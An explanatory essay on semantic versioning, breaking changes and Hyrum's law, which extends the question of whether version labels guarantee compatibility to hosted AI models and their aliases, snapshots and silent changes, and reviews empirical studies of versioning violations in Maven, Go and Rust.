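# Semantic versioning and trust in AI models and tools: what the record of software packages shows

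## Version numbers, breaking changes and the parts of a deployed AI system

Semantic versioning (SemVer) is a convention for numbering software releases. Each release has three whole numbers, as in 2.4.1. The provider, meaning whoever publishes the software, raises the first (major) number for an incompatible change, the second (minor) number for a compatible addition and the third (patch) number for a compatible fix. Someone maintaining a client, meaning the code or system that depends on the software, can then tell from the number whether an update should be safe. Providers of AI models, and of the tools that AI agents call, also attach version names to what they publish. A business that builds on them must decide, much as a programmer choosing a package does, whether the name gives enough reason to accept the new version or to believe that the old one hasn't changed.

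### The SemVer rules

Tom Preston-Werner, a cofounder of the code-hosting site GitHub, wrote the original semantic versioning specification. Three-part version numbers were already fairly common when it appeared in December 2009. Willison (2009), in *15th December 2009*, pointed out that the specification added a name and a written rule, so a project could say it used semantic versioning instead of explaining its compatibility policy in full. Version 2.0.0 followed in June 2013, and Haacked's *SemVer 2.0 Released* (2013) presents most of the changes as clarifications.

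Semantic versioning addresses a problem called "dependency hell". Large programs rely on packages that rely on other packages. If each accepts too narrow a range of versions, nobody can upgrade one package without new releases of everything that depends on it, but too wide a range eventually lets in an incompatible release. Version numbers with fixed meanings help developers choose a range between these extremes. In an example from SemVer's *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0*, a library called Firetruck uses a feature introduced in version 3.1.0 of a package called Ladder. Firetruck's developer can therefore accept any version of Ladder from 3.1.0 up to, but not including, 4.0.0.

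A project that uses SemVer must declare a public API, meaning the names, argument types and other parts of its interface through which other code may call it. The declaration can be in the code or in the documentation. "Incompatible" means incompatible with this declared API, so if a project hasn't declared one, its users have nothing to judge its version numbers against.

Once a provider releases a version, any change to its contents, however small, needs a new version number. Versions below 1.0.0 are for initial development and are exempt from the compatibility rules, so anything in them may change at any time. From 1.0.0 on, a patch release may contain only compatible bug fixes, where a bug fix is "an internal change that fixes incorrect behavior". Even a patch release therefore normally changes what the software does. A minor release adds functionality or marks existing functionality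 for removal. Any incompatible change to the public API, even a tiny one, requires a major release. Maintainers often resist this. In *Major version numbers are not sacred*, Preston-Werner, writing as mojombo (2022), replied "Either SemVer means something, or it doesn't" to their usual excuses, such as that hardly anyone uses the feature yet.

According to the specification's FAQ, a provider who discovers that a minor release accidentally broke compatibility should publish a new release that restores it, and may not alter the faulty one. Updating a package's dependencies without changing its public API counts as a compatible change.

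### What a client gets when a new release appears

Clients use version numbers in a dependency file. The example below lists three invented packages in the notation of npm, the package manager for JavaScript.

```json
"dependencies": {
  "ladder": "^3.1.0",
  "hose": "~3.1.0",
  "siren": "3.1.0"
}
```

The caret (^) and the tilde (~) both mark a version range, which accepts future releases automatically. The bare number is an exact pin, which accepts only that version. Suppose all three packages were at version 3.1.0 when the client's developer first installed them, and versions 3.1.1, 3.2.0 and 4.0.0 of each have since been released.

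| Entry | Versions it accepts | New install without a lock file | New install with the original lock file |
|---|---|---|---|
| ^3.1.0 | from 3.1.0 to below 4.0.0 | 3.2.0 | 3.1.0 |
| ~3.1.0 | from 3.1.0 to below 3.2.0 | 3.1.1 | 3.1.0 |
| 3.1.0 | 3.1.0 only | 3.1.0 | 3.1.0 |

The caret allows a narrower range of updates for versions below 1.0.0. In the worked example for npm's update command, ^0.4.0 includes 0.4.1 but not 0.5.0. This is npm's own compromise, since the SemVer exemption for these versions means that even 0.4.1 has no guarantee of compatibility.

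The last column depends on a lock file, which is needed because an exact pin fixes only the version of the package it names. npm's *package-locks* describes a package A that depends on B, which depends on C. Even if A pins B to 0.0.1, B may accept a range of versions of C. The next fresh install will then pick up a newly published version of C in that range, although neither A nor B has changed. A lock file prevents this by recording the whole tree of packages. npm's *package-lock.json* lists what is recorded for each package, including its exact version, where it came from and an integrity hash, a short string computed from the file's contents. If anyone alters the file, the hash no longer matches. A stricter install command, npm ci, installs only from the lock file. It stops with an error if the lock file and the dependency file disagree, and it never rewrites either.

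*Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 97 studies, places pins and lock files at one end of a spectrum and version ranges at the other. Pinned projects can reproduce their builds but miss automatic security patches and fall behind. Projects that use ranges get the patches but rely on the provider to number releases correctly.

### Source, binary and behavioural compatibility

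A breaking change is a change by the provider that can make a working client fail. Clients can fail in several ways, and OpenJDK, the project that develops the open-source version of Java, distinguishes three kinds of compatibility.

A new release is source compatible if the client's source code still compiles against it. *Breaking Bad?* (Ochoa, Degueule and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the JavaServlet library, which added a method to one of its interfaces in a minor release, from version 3.0.1 to 3.1.0. A class in the Spring testing framework that implements the interface will not compile against 3.1.0 until someone writes the missing method.

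A new release of a Java library is binary compatible if a client compiled against the old release still links to it, meaning that Java can still connect the client's calls to the library's methods. If the provider changes a method that returned nothing so that it returns text, an already compiled client that calls it stops with a "no such method" error. Recompiling the client without changing its code fixes the error.

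Behavioural compatibility concerns what the code does when it runs. For example, if a method that used to return an empty value for a missing key now raises an error, the client code still compiles and links, and it fails only when it meets a missing key.

Ochoa and colleagues note that none of these kinds of compatibility includes the others, so a release can meet one and fail another. Programmers also find the distinctions difficult. *What Java Developers Know About Compatibility, And Why This Matters* (Dietrich, Jezek and Brada, 2014) examined how well developers understand the rules. According to Chen and colleagues, experienced Java developers, the sort of people who choose version numbers, predicted binary compatibility correctly only about 60% of the time, and 27% of the time when source and binary compatibility differed.

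A behavioural break is a breaking change in what the software does while its interface stays the same. It does not have to make the software worse. Scikit-learn, a machine-learning library for Python, changed the default value of one setting in a standard classifier without changing how the classifier is called. Chen and colleagues cite a case in which its accuracy rose from 0.05 to 0.82. Most users would welcome that, but a client with a threshold tuned to the old outputs, or a researcher trying to reproduce an old result, would have reason to call it a break.

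In *Kinds of Compatibility*, Darcy grants that any observable difference could break some unknown application. Even a change in the reported version number could do so, since a program can refuse to run on later versions. If every such difference counted as breaking, every release would be a breaking one and the major number would rise every time. SemVer avoids this only because it requires providers to declare an interface, which separates what the provider promised from what the client merely noticed. That line is fairly easy to draw for a function that sorts a list, but it is much harder to say what the declared behaviour of a language model would be.

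### The layers of a deployed AI system

A package release is one artefact with one version number, but what users see as "the AI" usually has several parts, which may belong to different organisations. For example, a shop might run a customer-service assistant on a model it rents over the internet. The shop is then a deployer, an organisation that builds a product on a model it does not control. At least five things in its assistant can change separately.

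- The weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training has set and that determine how the model turns input into output. A provider who brings in a newly trained model replaces them all.
- Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller and more specific set of examples, such as the shop's past conversations. It produces either altered weights or a small add-on file, which belongs with the particular base model it was made for.
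- Serving software loads the weights onto hardware and generates text with them. Its settings include the numerical precision of the calculation and the procedure for picking each next word, and a change in either can give different answers from identical weights.
- The harness is the software around the model. It supplies the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives ahead of the user's message), decides how much of a long conversation the model sees again, and controls which tools it may use.
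- Tools are programs that the model can call, for instance to look up an order. Many reach it through an MCP server, a program that offers tools to AI agents through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. The model chooses among tools partly by their written descriptions, so a reworded description can change its choice.

These changes can all happen without altering the interface. The shop's code can send the same request to the same address and receive a reply in the same format from a different model. In package terms, any resulting failure is a behavioural break, which no compiler or linker will report.

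The version labels do not match the layers one to one either. A model name may cover both the weights and the provider's fine-tuning. The deployer's own release number, if there is one, covers its system prompt, and a tool run by a third company has its own version number or none. SemVer's guidance on dependencies gives an odd result when a deployer replaces the model underneath an assistant but keeps the request and reply formats. The deployer has updated a dependency without changing the public API, so the rules, taken literally, allow a patch or minor release, unless the deployer had declared something about how the assistant answers.

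### Alias and snapshot

The client of a package downloads files and keeps them, but the client of a hosted model sends text to the provider's machines and never holds the weights, so it can specify which model it wants only by the name in its request. That name may be an alias, which the provider can point at newer models as they come out, or a snapshot, which refers to one fixed model and often includes a date. For example, a provider might offer "model-x" as the alias and "model-x-2026-03-01" as the snapshot behind it (both names are made up).

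An alias resembles npm's "latest" tag, which points to one particular version and can move when a newer one appears. It also resembles a version range, but a developer who writes ^3.1.0 in a dependency file rules out 4.0.0. With an alias, the provider decides how large a change can arrive under the name.

A snapshot is the counterpart of an exact pin, but the lock file has no counterpart. An integrity hash has to be computed from a file. A deployer who downloads an open model, one whose weights the provider has published, can hash the weights and check them against that hash later, but a deployer who rents a model must rely on the provider's assurances, which vary in what they promise and which layers they cover. The provider can therefore make a silent change, a change in what it serves under an unchanged name or version label. An alias permits this more or less openly. Under a snapshot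 name, a silent change would breach what the name implies, and the client could detect it only by watching the model's answers.

### Three jobs for a version label

People use version labels for purposes that require quite different evidence. The simplest is to identify an artefact, so two programmers who both have Ladder 3.1.0 should have the same files. SemVer supports this by forbidding changes to released versions. A date or a hash would identify the files equally well, but neither shows whether two versions are compatible.

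Providers also use version numbers to state that a replacement is compatible, for example by numbering a release 3.2.0 rather than 4.0.0. This amounts to a prediction about clients the provider has mostly never seen, and it can be wrong even when made in good faith.

The most demanding use of a version number is to justify a client in skipping its own checks. Here, "trust mechanism" refers to this use. The term comes from Chen and colleagues, who list the "systematic failure" of semantic versioning as a trust mechanism among three open research challenges, because non-major releases so often contain breaking changes that the version number does not indicate.

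The SemVer specification is ambiguous about whether a version number guarantees compatibility. In its example, a package called Firetruck depends on one called Ladder, and when Ladder 3.1.1 and 3.2.0 appear, Firetruck's developer can "know that they will be compatible". The next paragraph says a responsible developer will "want to verify that any package upgrades function as advertised". Under the second passage, the number helps developers plan upgrades, but they still have to test them. Practice has often followed the first passage, since a project with a caret range, few tests and no lock file takes in new releases without anyone checking them.

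Whether a client can reasonably skip the check depends on more than the label. Let *p* be the probability that a release with a reassuring label breaks the client anyway, *L* the loss if the break goes unnoticed, *c* the cost of checking and *q* the share of such breaks that the check would catch. Checking is worthwhile when *pqL* is greater than *c*. When *p* is small, skipping the check may be reasonable for a hobby website but not for a bank, which has more to lose. A client whose tests catch very little gains little from running them, whatever the label. The record of past releases can provide estimates of *p* and, to some extent, *q*. A client that uses a package needs to check only once per upgrade, because the files don't change in between. A model behind an alias can change on any day without the client upgrading anything, so the client has to keep checking and can only guess how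 often.

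## Arguments about whether a version number can vouch for behaviour

Careless maintainers cause many broken updates. Some critics of SemVer go further and argue that even a perfectly careful provider could not choose a number that guarantees a client will keep working. Their essays and talks add up to roughly this argument:

1. Under SemVer, a change counts as incompatible only relative to a declared interface.
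2. Clients also rely on behaviour that nobody declared.
3. No procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two behave the same.
4. When someone does observe a difference, the difference alone doesn't show whether it is a regression or a fix.
5. So a version number cannot guarantee that an update will leave a client working.

The conclusion follows from the first two claims alone, because a provider can obey every rule and still break a client that relies on something undeclared. The other two answer the objection that better tools might discover the undeclared behaviour and compute the right number. All four claims are true in some sense, and the disagreement is mostly about how much they rule out.

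### Declared interfaces and Hyrum's law

Under SemVer, a public API should be "clear and precise", but declarations tend to be precise about names and types and much vaguer about behaviour. *The Cutting Edge of Versioning* (Krycho, 2024) gives the example of a collection type that has always fetched any item in the same short time, whatever the collection's size. In a new release, the time grows with the size. If the provider never promised speed, people can dispute whether this is a breaking change. Programmers call such disputes "SemVer lawyering".

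The programmer David Chisnall attributes the problem to SemVer being "used to version implementations, not interfaces". Howard's *version interfaces not implementations* (2024) sets out the same thesis at length. When version numbers track implementations, "backwards compatibility" has to cover everything from renaming a library's most popular function to no longer letting programs reuse memory they have just freed. A separate version number for the interface would help with the renamed function, but with the memory change only if the interface had a rule about using freed memory.

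Hyrum Wright, an engineer at Google, worked on changes across the company's whole codebase and saw very simple library changes cause failures in distant systems. He concluded that once an API has enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody", whatever the contract promises. Programmers call this Hyrum's law. In the extreme case, users collectively rely on every detail of the implementation, so any change breaks someone's code.

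In a chapter on dependency management, engineers at Google list changes that fall outside most declared interfaces, such as a one-millisecond delay, a new format for log messages, or a new order for results that the documentation calls unordered. They also describe what happened after Google published its C++ library for command-line flags and outside developers began maintaining a separate version. A few projects came to rely on the two versions behaving alike, and their builds broke when Google's library teams adjusted undocumented details of the internal version. The resulting dispute significantly delayed an optimisation worth thousands of processors, in a library that 250 million lines of code depended on.

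Krycho thinks that a "sufficient" number of users may be only tens or dozens. He worked on LinkedIn's website, which was built on the Ember framework, and recalls that every minor Ember upgrade broke about 20,000 of the site's 30,000 tests, usually because the site had come to rely on something like the order in which two internal functions finished. This is one engineer's recollection, and a test can fail while the product still works, but his account suggests that the law applies outside Google.

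Hyrum's law is too strong if taken literally, because nobody relies on most of a program's observable behaviour. But it does show that a provider can't safely assume any particular detail is unused. Marking details as internal helps only partly, since Chen and colleagues report that clients keep using internal interfaces despite explicit warnings.

The Google engineers conclude that no change is breaking or non-breaking in itself, only for particular users. Package managers that rely on a single version number can therefore reject updates that are safe for a client and accept ones that are not. Suppose a library has two functions, Foo and Bar, and its provider changes Bar incompatibly. The provider must raise the major number, and package managers will then refuse the update to clients that use only Foo, although it would work for them. They can also accept a patch release that reorders some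 results and breaks a client.

### What undecidability rules out

No program can correctly decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two give the same output for every input. To prove this, suppose such a checker existed. Take any program M and any input x. Let A be a program that ignores its own input, runs M on x and prints 0 if M finishes. Let B be a program that just prints 0. A and B behave alike exactly when M finishes on x, so the checker could determine whether any program finishes on any input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

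Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, generalises the result. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. So no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it behaves like version 3.1.0. The same applies to meeting most written specifications.

Two versions can still be compared in some cases, because the theorem concerns a single procedure that must give a correct answer for every program. A useful checker can answer "don't know" when a case is too hard. It can compare two versions that share nearly all their code, or exhaustively test a function that accepts only the twelve months of the year. A single input on which two versions give different outputs proves that they differ. Because the problem is undecidable, no checker can promise to prove sameness in every case.

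When someone publishes a new version of a package for the Elm programming language, the package manager compares its types with those of the old version. It requires a minor number for an added function and a major one for anything removed or changed. Rust has a similar but optional tool, cargo-semver-checks. It needs a long list of rules, and Krycho mentions that Rust's documentation has almost 10,000 words on the ways a change can break clients. One such change is adding a private field to a record whose fields were all public, which breaks any client that builds the record directly.

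But types describe only part of behaviour. Rich Hickey, who created the programming language Clojure, made this point on the CaSE Podcast with a function that reverses a list. Its type specifies that it takes a list and returns a list of the same kind of thing, which would also be true if it returned the list unchanged. Tests can check more, including speed, but only for the cases someone thought to write. Chen and colleagues find that tools for computing version numbers reliably catch interface changes but miss behavioural ones. The usual obstacles are therefore that nobody has written down the behaviour to check and that there are too many inputs to try, which are more mundane problems than Rice's theorem.

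### Regressions and fixes

In software testing, an "oracle" is whatever decides whether an output is correct. The oracle problem is that often the only oracle is a person's judgement. Suppose a function that reads dates used to turn "29 February 2023", which doesn't exist, into 1 March, and now raises an error. The provider would call this a fix, but it would break the import of a client whose old records are full of bad dates. A tool that compares the two versions can show only that their outputs differ, not which output is correct.

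The Google engineers point out that even if every package had tests, a tool could notice when a release required changes to those tests, but it would still struggle to tell a behavioural change from a fix to behaviour that nobody intended.

Cannon (2020), in *Why I don't like SemVer anymore*, asks whether a Python package that starts to issue a new warning should raise its major, minor or patch number. The warning fixes nothing and adds no feature, but many developers run their code with a setting that turns warnings into errors, so a new warning can make their code fail. Cannon, who helps to develop Python, polled Twitter users and found no consensus. Python's own automated tests had once failed for everyone because a package introduced a warning in a bug-fix release.

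Krycho replies that the question is hard in general but "fairly clear most of the time in individual scenarios". His example is a provider who drops one of the ways of calling a function, which is an easy case because it changes the interface. His reply is only half convincing for changes of behaviour, because providers usually know what they meant to change but not who had been relying on the old behaviour.

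The client only needs to decide whether its own import still runs, not whether the change to the date function is a fix or a regression. The oracle problem is therefore a much bigger obstacle for a provider choosing a label for everyone than for a client testing its own use.

### Contract, hint or mistake

Programmers who accept most of this still disagree about what a version number is. Some see it as a contract. *Version numbers*, an essay on Python packaging, takes this view and says, for example, that a web server written for version 3 of the web framework Django should work with any later release below version 4. Krycho calls versioning a "socio-technical contract", usually an unwritten one that users enforce by getting angry. He argues that contracts exist precisely to deal with ambiguous cases, and that a provider should state a policy, keep to it and settle the hard cases as they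 arise.

Krycho applies this to TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. Its developers put breaking changes in minor releases because, they argue, almost any change to a compiler breaks someone's code. He answers that they could declare the detection of more errors to be a bug fix, and a change in how the compiler infers types to be a breaking change. This is a good reply to Hyrum's law because it distinguishes breaking a client's code from violating the contract. It also limits what the contract is worth to the client, whose code can stop working even when the developers have kept to it.

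The programming language Go has a stricter version of the contract. Go programs refer to a package by an import path, which works as its full name. *Semantic Import Versioning* (Cox, 2018) sets out the import compatibility rule, which requires a new package with the same path as an old one to be backwards compatible with it. *Semantic Import Versioning is unsound* (Bourgon, 2020) explains that a provider who makes a breaking change at version 1 or above must therefore change the module's name as well as its major number. The Go team's case for such promises rests partly on Go's own history. Before Go 1, stable snapshots came out about monthly with significant incompatible changes, and The Go Blog reports that adoption accelerated straight after Go 1 promised compatibility. The team believes the promise was a key reason, though a first stable release would probably have attracted users anyway.

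The best reply is that a rule about names can't stop a provider from misjudging behaviour. *Go vgo*, an essay on Go's scheme, describes how gRPC, a library for communication between programs, changed the effect of its setting for maximum message size, contrary to SemVer. gRPC had added two new settings, and the old one could have kept its former effect by calling them. After that, users had reason to wonder whether the maintainers would do it again. Cox's own design makes some allowance for this risk. Most package managers install the newest version that the rules permit, but Go picks the oldest that meets every stated requirement, because the developers of the dependent packages probably tested against something close to it.

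Others treat the number as a hint about what the maintainer intended. In *semver will not save you* (2021), Hynek Schlawack, a Python developer, calls SemVer "a TL;DR of the changelog". He wrote it after users of the Python package cryptography complained that its switch to Rust for low-level code had broken their builds. Many of them thought SemVer would have protected them, but the switch wouldn't have required a new major number, because changing how a package is built doesn't alter its public interface. In his almost 20 years of experience, accidental breakage far outweighs intentional breakage, and a maintainer can't announce an accident in advance. He argues that relying on the number means relying on software having no bugs. He advises clients to pin exact versions, try updates regularly and accept them only if their tests pass.

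This seems right about the evidence that a version number carries, but the advice assumes that clients are able to follow it. *The Semantics of Semantic Versioning?* (2020) observes that clients want stability but also want new releases to arrive automatically. The Google engineers note that SemVer became standard partly because it requires neither tests nor any knowledge of who uses a package. They think it works well enough for a client with a few carefully chosen dependencies.

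A third camp regards the whole scheme as a mistake. In a 2016 talk called "Spec-ulation", Hickey asked what would happen if nobody ever broke compatibility. His answer, as ezyang (2016) summarises it in *Thoughts about Spec-ulation (Rich Hickey)*, is that a provider who wants to change a function incompatibly should give the new one a different name and leave the old one in place. On the CaSE Podcast, Hickey explained that a function can safely keep its name if it changes to require less from its callers or provide more to them, but not the reverse. akkartik (2017) calls SemVer a misguided attempt to fix something that is past fixing, and wants anyone who changes behaviour to rename instead.

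ezyang, a Haskell programmer, sympathises but objects that old functions can be harmful. The C function gets, for example, stayed in use far longer than it should have. Old and new copies of a library also can't always coexist. If each stores dates in its own internal format, a client can't pass a date from one to the other. There is a further difficulty, which renaming shares with SemVer. Someone still has to notice that behaviour has changed and decide whether the change matters. If every bug fix that might upset a client needed a new name, hardly any name would last.

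### Sameness and compatibility in language models

A provider can document a language model's request and reply formats as exactly as any library's, but nobody has a full specification of what the model should answer. Nearly all the behaviour that a deployer cares about is therefore undeclared, and Hyrum's law applies fully to it. Rice's theorem matters less, because a model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens (words and pieces of words) and a maximum prompt length, so it has finitely many possible prompts. There are still far too many to test, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ prompts of just ten tokens.

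A model's outputs also vary randomly. At each step the model assigns every token a score *z*, and the serving software usually picks a token with probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where the "temperature" *T* controls how varied the choices are. The scores can also differ between identical requests, because the hardware and other users' requests in the same batch affect the arithmetic. Two different replies to the same prompt are therefore not evidence that the model has changed.

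A definition of sameness has to compare probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, adopt such a definition from earlier work by Gao and colleagues. Let *P* and *Q* be the distributions of replies from two APIs, or from one API at two times. The two are equivalent if *P*(*y* | *x*) = *Q*(*y* | *x*) for every prompt *x* and every reply *y*.

This standard suits a researcher who wants to repeat an experiment, or a regulator who has assessed one model and wants to know that the provider still serves it. Statistical tests can check for departures from the standard, but it is too strict for judging compatibility. A single step of fine-tuning violates it, and so does any change that makes a shop's AI assistant slightly more likely to write "Yes, we do" than "Yes". Any deliberate fix violates it too, even one that stops the assistant from revealing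 customers' addresses.

Equal average scores, on the other hand, are too weak. Suppose two models each answer 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly, but the old one fails on the first hundred questions and the new one on the second hundred. The average hasn't moved, yet a client that asks only questions of the second kind goes from complete success to complete failure. (Each such loss is a negative flip.)

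Average accuracy can also stay the same while the distribution of errors changes. For example, an old model might have a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, while a new one is always right on 90% of questions and always wrong on the rest. A client that asks each question three times and takes the majority answer would get 97.2% right with the old model, if the attempts are independent, but only 90% with the new one.

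A workable standard lies between the two and depends on the client. The client chooses the prompts that matter to it, a test of whether a reply is acceptable, and a tolerance. The new model is compatible for that client if, on each prompt, the probability of an acceptable reply falls by no more than the tolerance. The provider can't put this in a version number, because each client has its own prompts and tests. The standard also misses anything outside the chosen prompts, such as a hidden backdoor, which requiring strict sameness would rule out.

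Snapshot names come close to Hickey's advice to rename whatever changes. With a hosted service, though, the old version remains available only while the provider keeps running it. According to ezyang (2018), the payments company Stripe keeps old versions running and pins each customer to the API version that was current when the customer signed up. A provider that did the same with large models would have to keep every old set of weights available on expensive hardware.

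### How small risks accumulate

Even when a version label is fairly reliable, a client that takes many updates can face a high risk of breaking. If each update independently has a 2% chance of breaking the client, the chance of at least one break in 50 updates is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. That chance passes 50% at the 35th update. If the client's tests catch four in five breaks before they do harm, the risk of a harmful break falls to 0.4% per update, or about 18% over 50 updates.

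Breaks are independent if a break in one update doesn't change the chance of a break in the next. In real updates they often aren't, because the same careless provider may issue several updates, or several packages may share a faulty dependency. Suppose one client in 50 relies on fragile internal details and breaks at every update, while the others never break. The average risk per update is still 2%, but only 2% of clients ever break. At the other extreme, if each client breaks at exactly one of the 50 updates, and it is equally likely to be any of them, the risk per update is again 2% but every client breaks once. A 2% risk per update is therefore compatible with an overall risk anywhere from 2% to 100%.

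A client of a package can at least count the updates it has accepted, but a deployer that uses a model through an alias may have no such count to use instead of the 50.

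## Package releases compared with their version numbers

Most version numbers might be right even if none can guarantee compatibility. Researchers have checked hundreds of thousands of releases without questioning the maintainers or running the software. They use a tool that lists the public functions, types and other parts of the interface in two successive releases of a package, say 2.3.0 and 2.4.0. The tool compares the lists and reports every change that could break a client, such as a missing function or an extra required argument. If it reports any and the major number hasn't risen, the later release violates SemVer.

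The result depends on what the tool counts as a break. Raemaekers, van Deursen and Visser (2017), in *Semantic versioning and impact of breaking changes in the Maven repository*, checked only binary compatibility, because full compatibility is undecidable. They say this underestimates breaking changes, since a client can link without error and then behave differently.

### Two verdicts on Maven Central

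Raemaekers and colleagues analysed a July 2011 copy of Maven Central, the most popular public repository of Java packages, which held about 145,000 compiled files from 22,205 libraries. They found a breaking change in 35.7% of minor releases and 23.8% of patch releases. The figure for major releases, where SemVer permits such changes, was 35.9%. An earlier paper on the project, *Semantic versioning versus breaking changes* (2014), concluded from the similar rates for major and minor releases that version numbers gave developers no information about the stability of interfaces. That conclusion was too strong even on these figures, since fewer patch releases contained breaking changes.

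The test was also somewhat unfair to the maintainers. Van Deursen, a member of the team, notes in *Semantic Versioning?* that the data begin years before the SemVer specification appeared, so many of these maintainers had never agreed to follow it. The tool also treated every public class as part of the interface, but Java developers often had to make a class public just so other parts of their own library could use it.

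Ochoa and colleagues repeated the study with a different tool, stricter filters and seven more years of releases. They found that 83.4% of 119,879 upgrades (steps from one release to the next) complied with SemVer. They rejected the claim that maintainers break interfaces without regard for version numbers. Even so, 20.1% of non-major releases contained a breaking change.

They also ran their new method on the old data, which helps separate the effect of the method from the effect of time. The table gives the share of upgrades with at least one breaking change, and its last column comes from a study of the Go language.

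| Kind of upgrade | Maven to 2011, original method | Maven to 2011, new method | Maven to 2018, new method | Go, 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 35.9% | 72.7% | 61.8% | 59.6% |
| Minor | 35.7% | about 50% | 37.9% | 37.9% |
| Patch | 23.8% | 24.2% | 14.6% | 25.1% |
| Minor and patch together | 29.0% | 30.5% | 20.1% | 28.6% |
| Below version 1.0.0 | not separated | 39.3% | 26.7% | 28.4% |
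| Number of upgrades | 80,589 | 11,384 | 119,879 | 124,532 |

Development of the original tool, Clirr, had stopped in 2005, and a later comparison of nine such tools found it the least sound. Ochoa and colleagues built theirs on a more accurate program, japicmp. They also dropped every package that no outside project depended on, because much of what people publish on Maven Central isn't used as a library. Only 17% of the old collection passed this filter. They left out release candidates, other test versions, and packages written in languages other than Java, and they ignored changes to parts of an interface that the developers had marked as unstable. Finally, they corrected the order of releases. If a maintainer publishes a late fix numbered 2.4 after 3.0, the original method compares 2.4 with 3.0.

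On the old data, the new tool and filters hardly changed the share of non-major releases that broke something, which went from 29.0% to 30.5%, but they produced a wide gap between major and minor releases. The claim that the version number carries no information therefore doesn't hold under the better method, although the re-analysed old data include only 253 major upgrades. The earlier finding that about three in ten non-major releases broke something still holds for the old data. Adding newer releases lowered the rate to 20.1%. Ochoa and colleagues changed the tool and the filters together, so it is unclear from their figures how much each contributed.

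The share of non-major releases with a breaking change fell from 67.7% in 2005 to 16.0% in 2018. Most of the fall came before 2011, when the SemVer specification was barely a year old, so SemVer probably doesn't explain most of it. Ochoa and colleagues found no plausible explanation for the slower decline after that. Major releases and releases below 1.0.0 also broke less often in 2018 than in 2005, although SemVer allows breaking changes in both. Part of the improvement therefore probably came from maintainers breaking interfaces less often rather than numbering the breaks better.

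Even in the newer data, most breaking upgrades come without the warning of a new major version number. Among upgrades from version 1.0.0 on, 21,371 contained a breaking change, and only 1,503 of these, or 7%, were major releases. A major release is far more likely to break something than a patch release, but only 2% of upgrades are major. Breaking minor and patch releases do tend to contain fewer breaking changes, with medians of 9 and 5, compared with 28 for breaking major releases.

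### Go and Rust

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Semantic Versioning in Golang Ecosystem* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) applied the same method to 5,604 Go libraries on GitHub. It reports that 86.3% of upgrades complied with SemVer, compared with 83.4% in Maven. However, 28.6% of non-major upgrades broke the interface, a higher share than Maven's 20.1%.

The two comparisons disagree because of releases below 1.0.0. SemVer exempts these from its compatibility rules, so they count as compliant whatever they change, and a collection of libraries that never reached 1.0.0 would score 100%. Such releases make up half of the Go upgrades but only 16% of the Maven ones. The rate for non-major releases is more useful to a client because it covers only releases that SemVer requires to be backward compatible.

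Go's result is a little surprising, because its designers set a strict import compatibility rule. The rule may be partly responsible. A new major version needs a new module name, so every client has to edit its code to use it, and maintainers may be tempted to call a breaking release minor. Only 1.5% of the Go upgrades were major. This explanation is a guess, and Li and colleagues don't test it.

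Li and colleagues found that the monthly rate of breaks in non-major upgrades fell from 36.3% in September 2018 to 7.8% in March 2023. For most of that period it stayed between 17.5% and 26.0%. The steep part of the fall came in the last seven months and is unexplained, so the rate may not stay at 7.8%. In a random sample of 100 breaks reported by their tool, 91% were real, but they had no benchmark for estimating how many it missed.

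The Rust evidence covers fewer releases, but each violation was checked more carefully. Nowak, Staniewski and colleagues (*Accelerating package expansion in Rust through development of a semantic versioning tool*, 2023) ran the tool cargo-semver-checks on the 1,000 most downloaded Rust packages, known as crates. For each reported violation they wrote a "witness", a few lines of client code that compile with the old release but not with the new one. They confirmed at least one violation in 470 of 14,389 non-major releases, or 3.3%, and in 173 of the 1,000 crates.

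Both figures are probably too low. The team skipped 151 reports because writing a witness for each was too laborious. They also excluded releases that maintainers had "yanked", or withdrawn so that new projects won't use them. Nowak and colleagues cite a study in which SemVer violations were the leading reason for yanking, at 43%. The method therefore misses many mistakes that maintainers noticed and fixed, though these may have affected clients first.

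The newest measurement gives much higher rates. Hassnain (2026), in *CratesBump*, randomly sampled releases from across the Rust repository, each from a different crate, ran a recent version of the same tool on them, and read the code behind every warning. At least 14.9% of the minor releases and 8.7% of the patch releases broke the public interface. The tool could check only 101 minor and 103 patch releases, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 9.2% to 23.1% for minor releases and 4.7% to 15.8% for patch releases.

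Improvements in the tool explain little of the difference from 3.3%. When Hassnain used only the rules that existed in mid-2023, the rates were still 12.9% and 6.8%. A likelier reason is that Nowak and colleagues studied popular crates, whose many users can complain to the maintainers. The researchers also required failing code for almost every case and tested only each crate's default features. Hassnain hasn't tested which of these differences matters.

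Hassnain's figures also use a different reading of the rules. For versions below 1.0.0, Cargo, Rust's package manager, treats a change from 0.4.5 to 0.5.0 as breaking and a change from 0.4.5 to 0.4.6 as compatible, as npm's caret does. Of the 101 minor releases in the sample, 92 were below 1.0.0. Li and Ochoa and their colleagues would have counted all 92 as compliant.

Cargo's default version ranges are based on the same interpretation, which protects clients when maintainers number a breaking change correctly. Hassnain examined about 570,000 releases below 1.0.0 whose version numbers marked a breaking change, and the 1.2 million dependency links to them. Only 2.2% of the links would have accepted the new release automatically. Package managers enforce the ranges reliably, so the weak point is the maintainer's choice of number.

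### Releases, packages and clients

Percentages from these studies are easy to mix up. In the Rust sample, for example, the same 470 releases with violations make up 3.3% of releases but affect 17% of crates. The 17% might matter more to someone choosing a crate, and the 3.3% to someone deciding whether to accept one update. The average crate in the sample had about 14 releases. If every release had carried the same 3.3% risk, a crate with 14 releases would have had a 37% chance of at least one violation. The actual share of crates affected was less than half of that, partly because some crates have far more releases than others and partly, it seems, because some maintainers make the mistake repeatedly. If so, a crate's own history is more useful to a client than the average for Rust.

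A breaking change affects a client only if the client uses the code that changed. Ochoa and colleagues sampled 15,701 pairs, each made up of a Java client and the next release of a library it used, and checked whether the client used anything the release had broken. It did in 7.9% of cases. The rate was 5.0% for patch releases, 7.8% for minor, 11.7% for major and 16.8% for releases below 1.0.0. Most breaking changes were in code that no client in the repository used.

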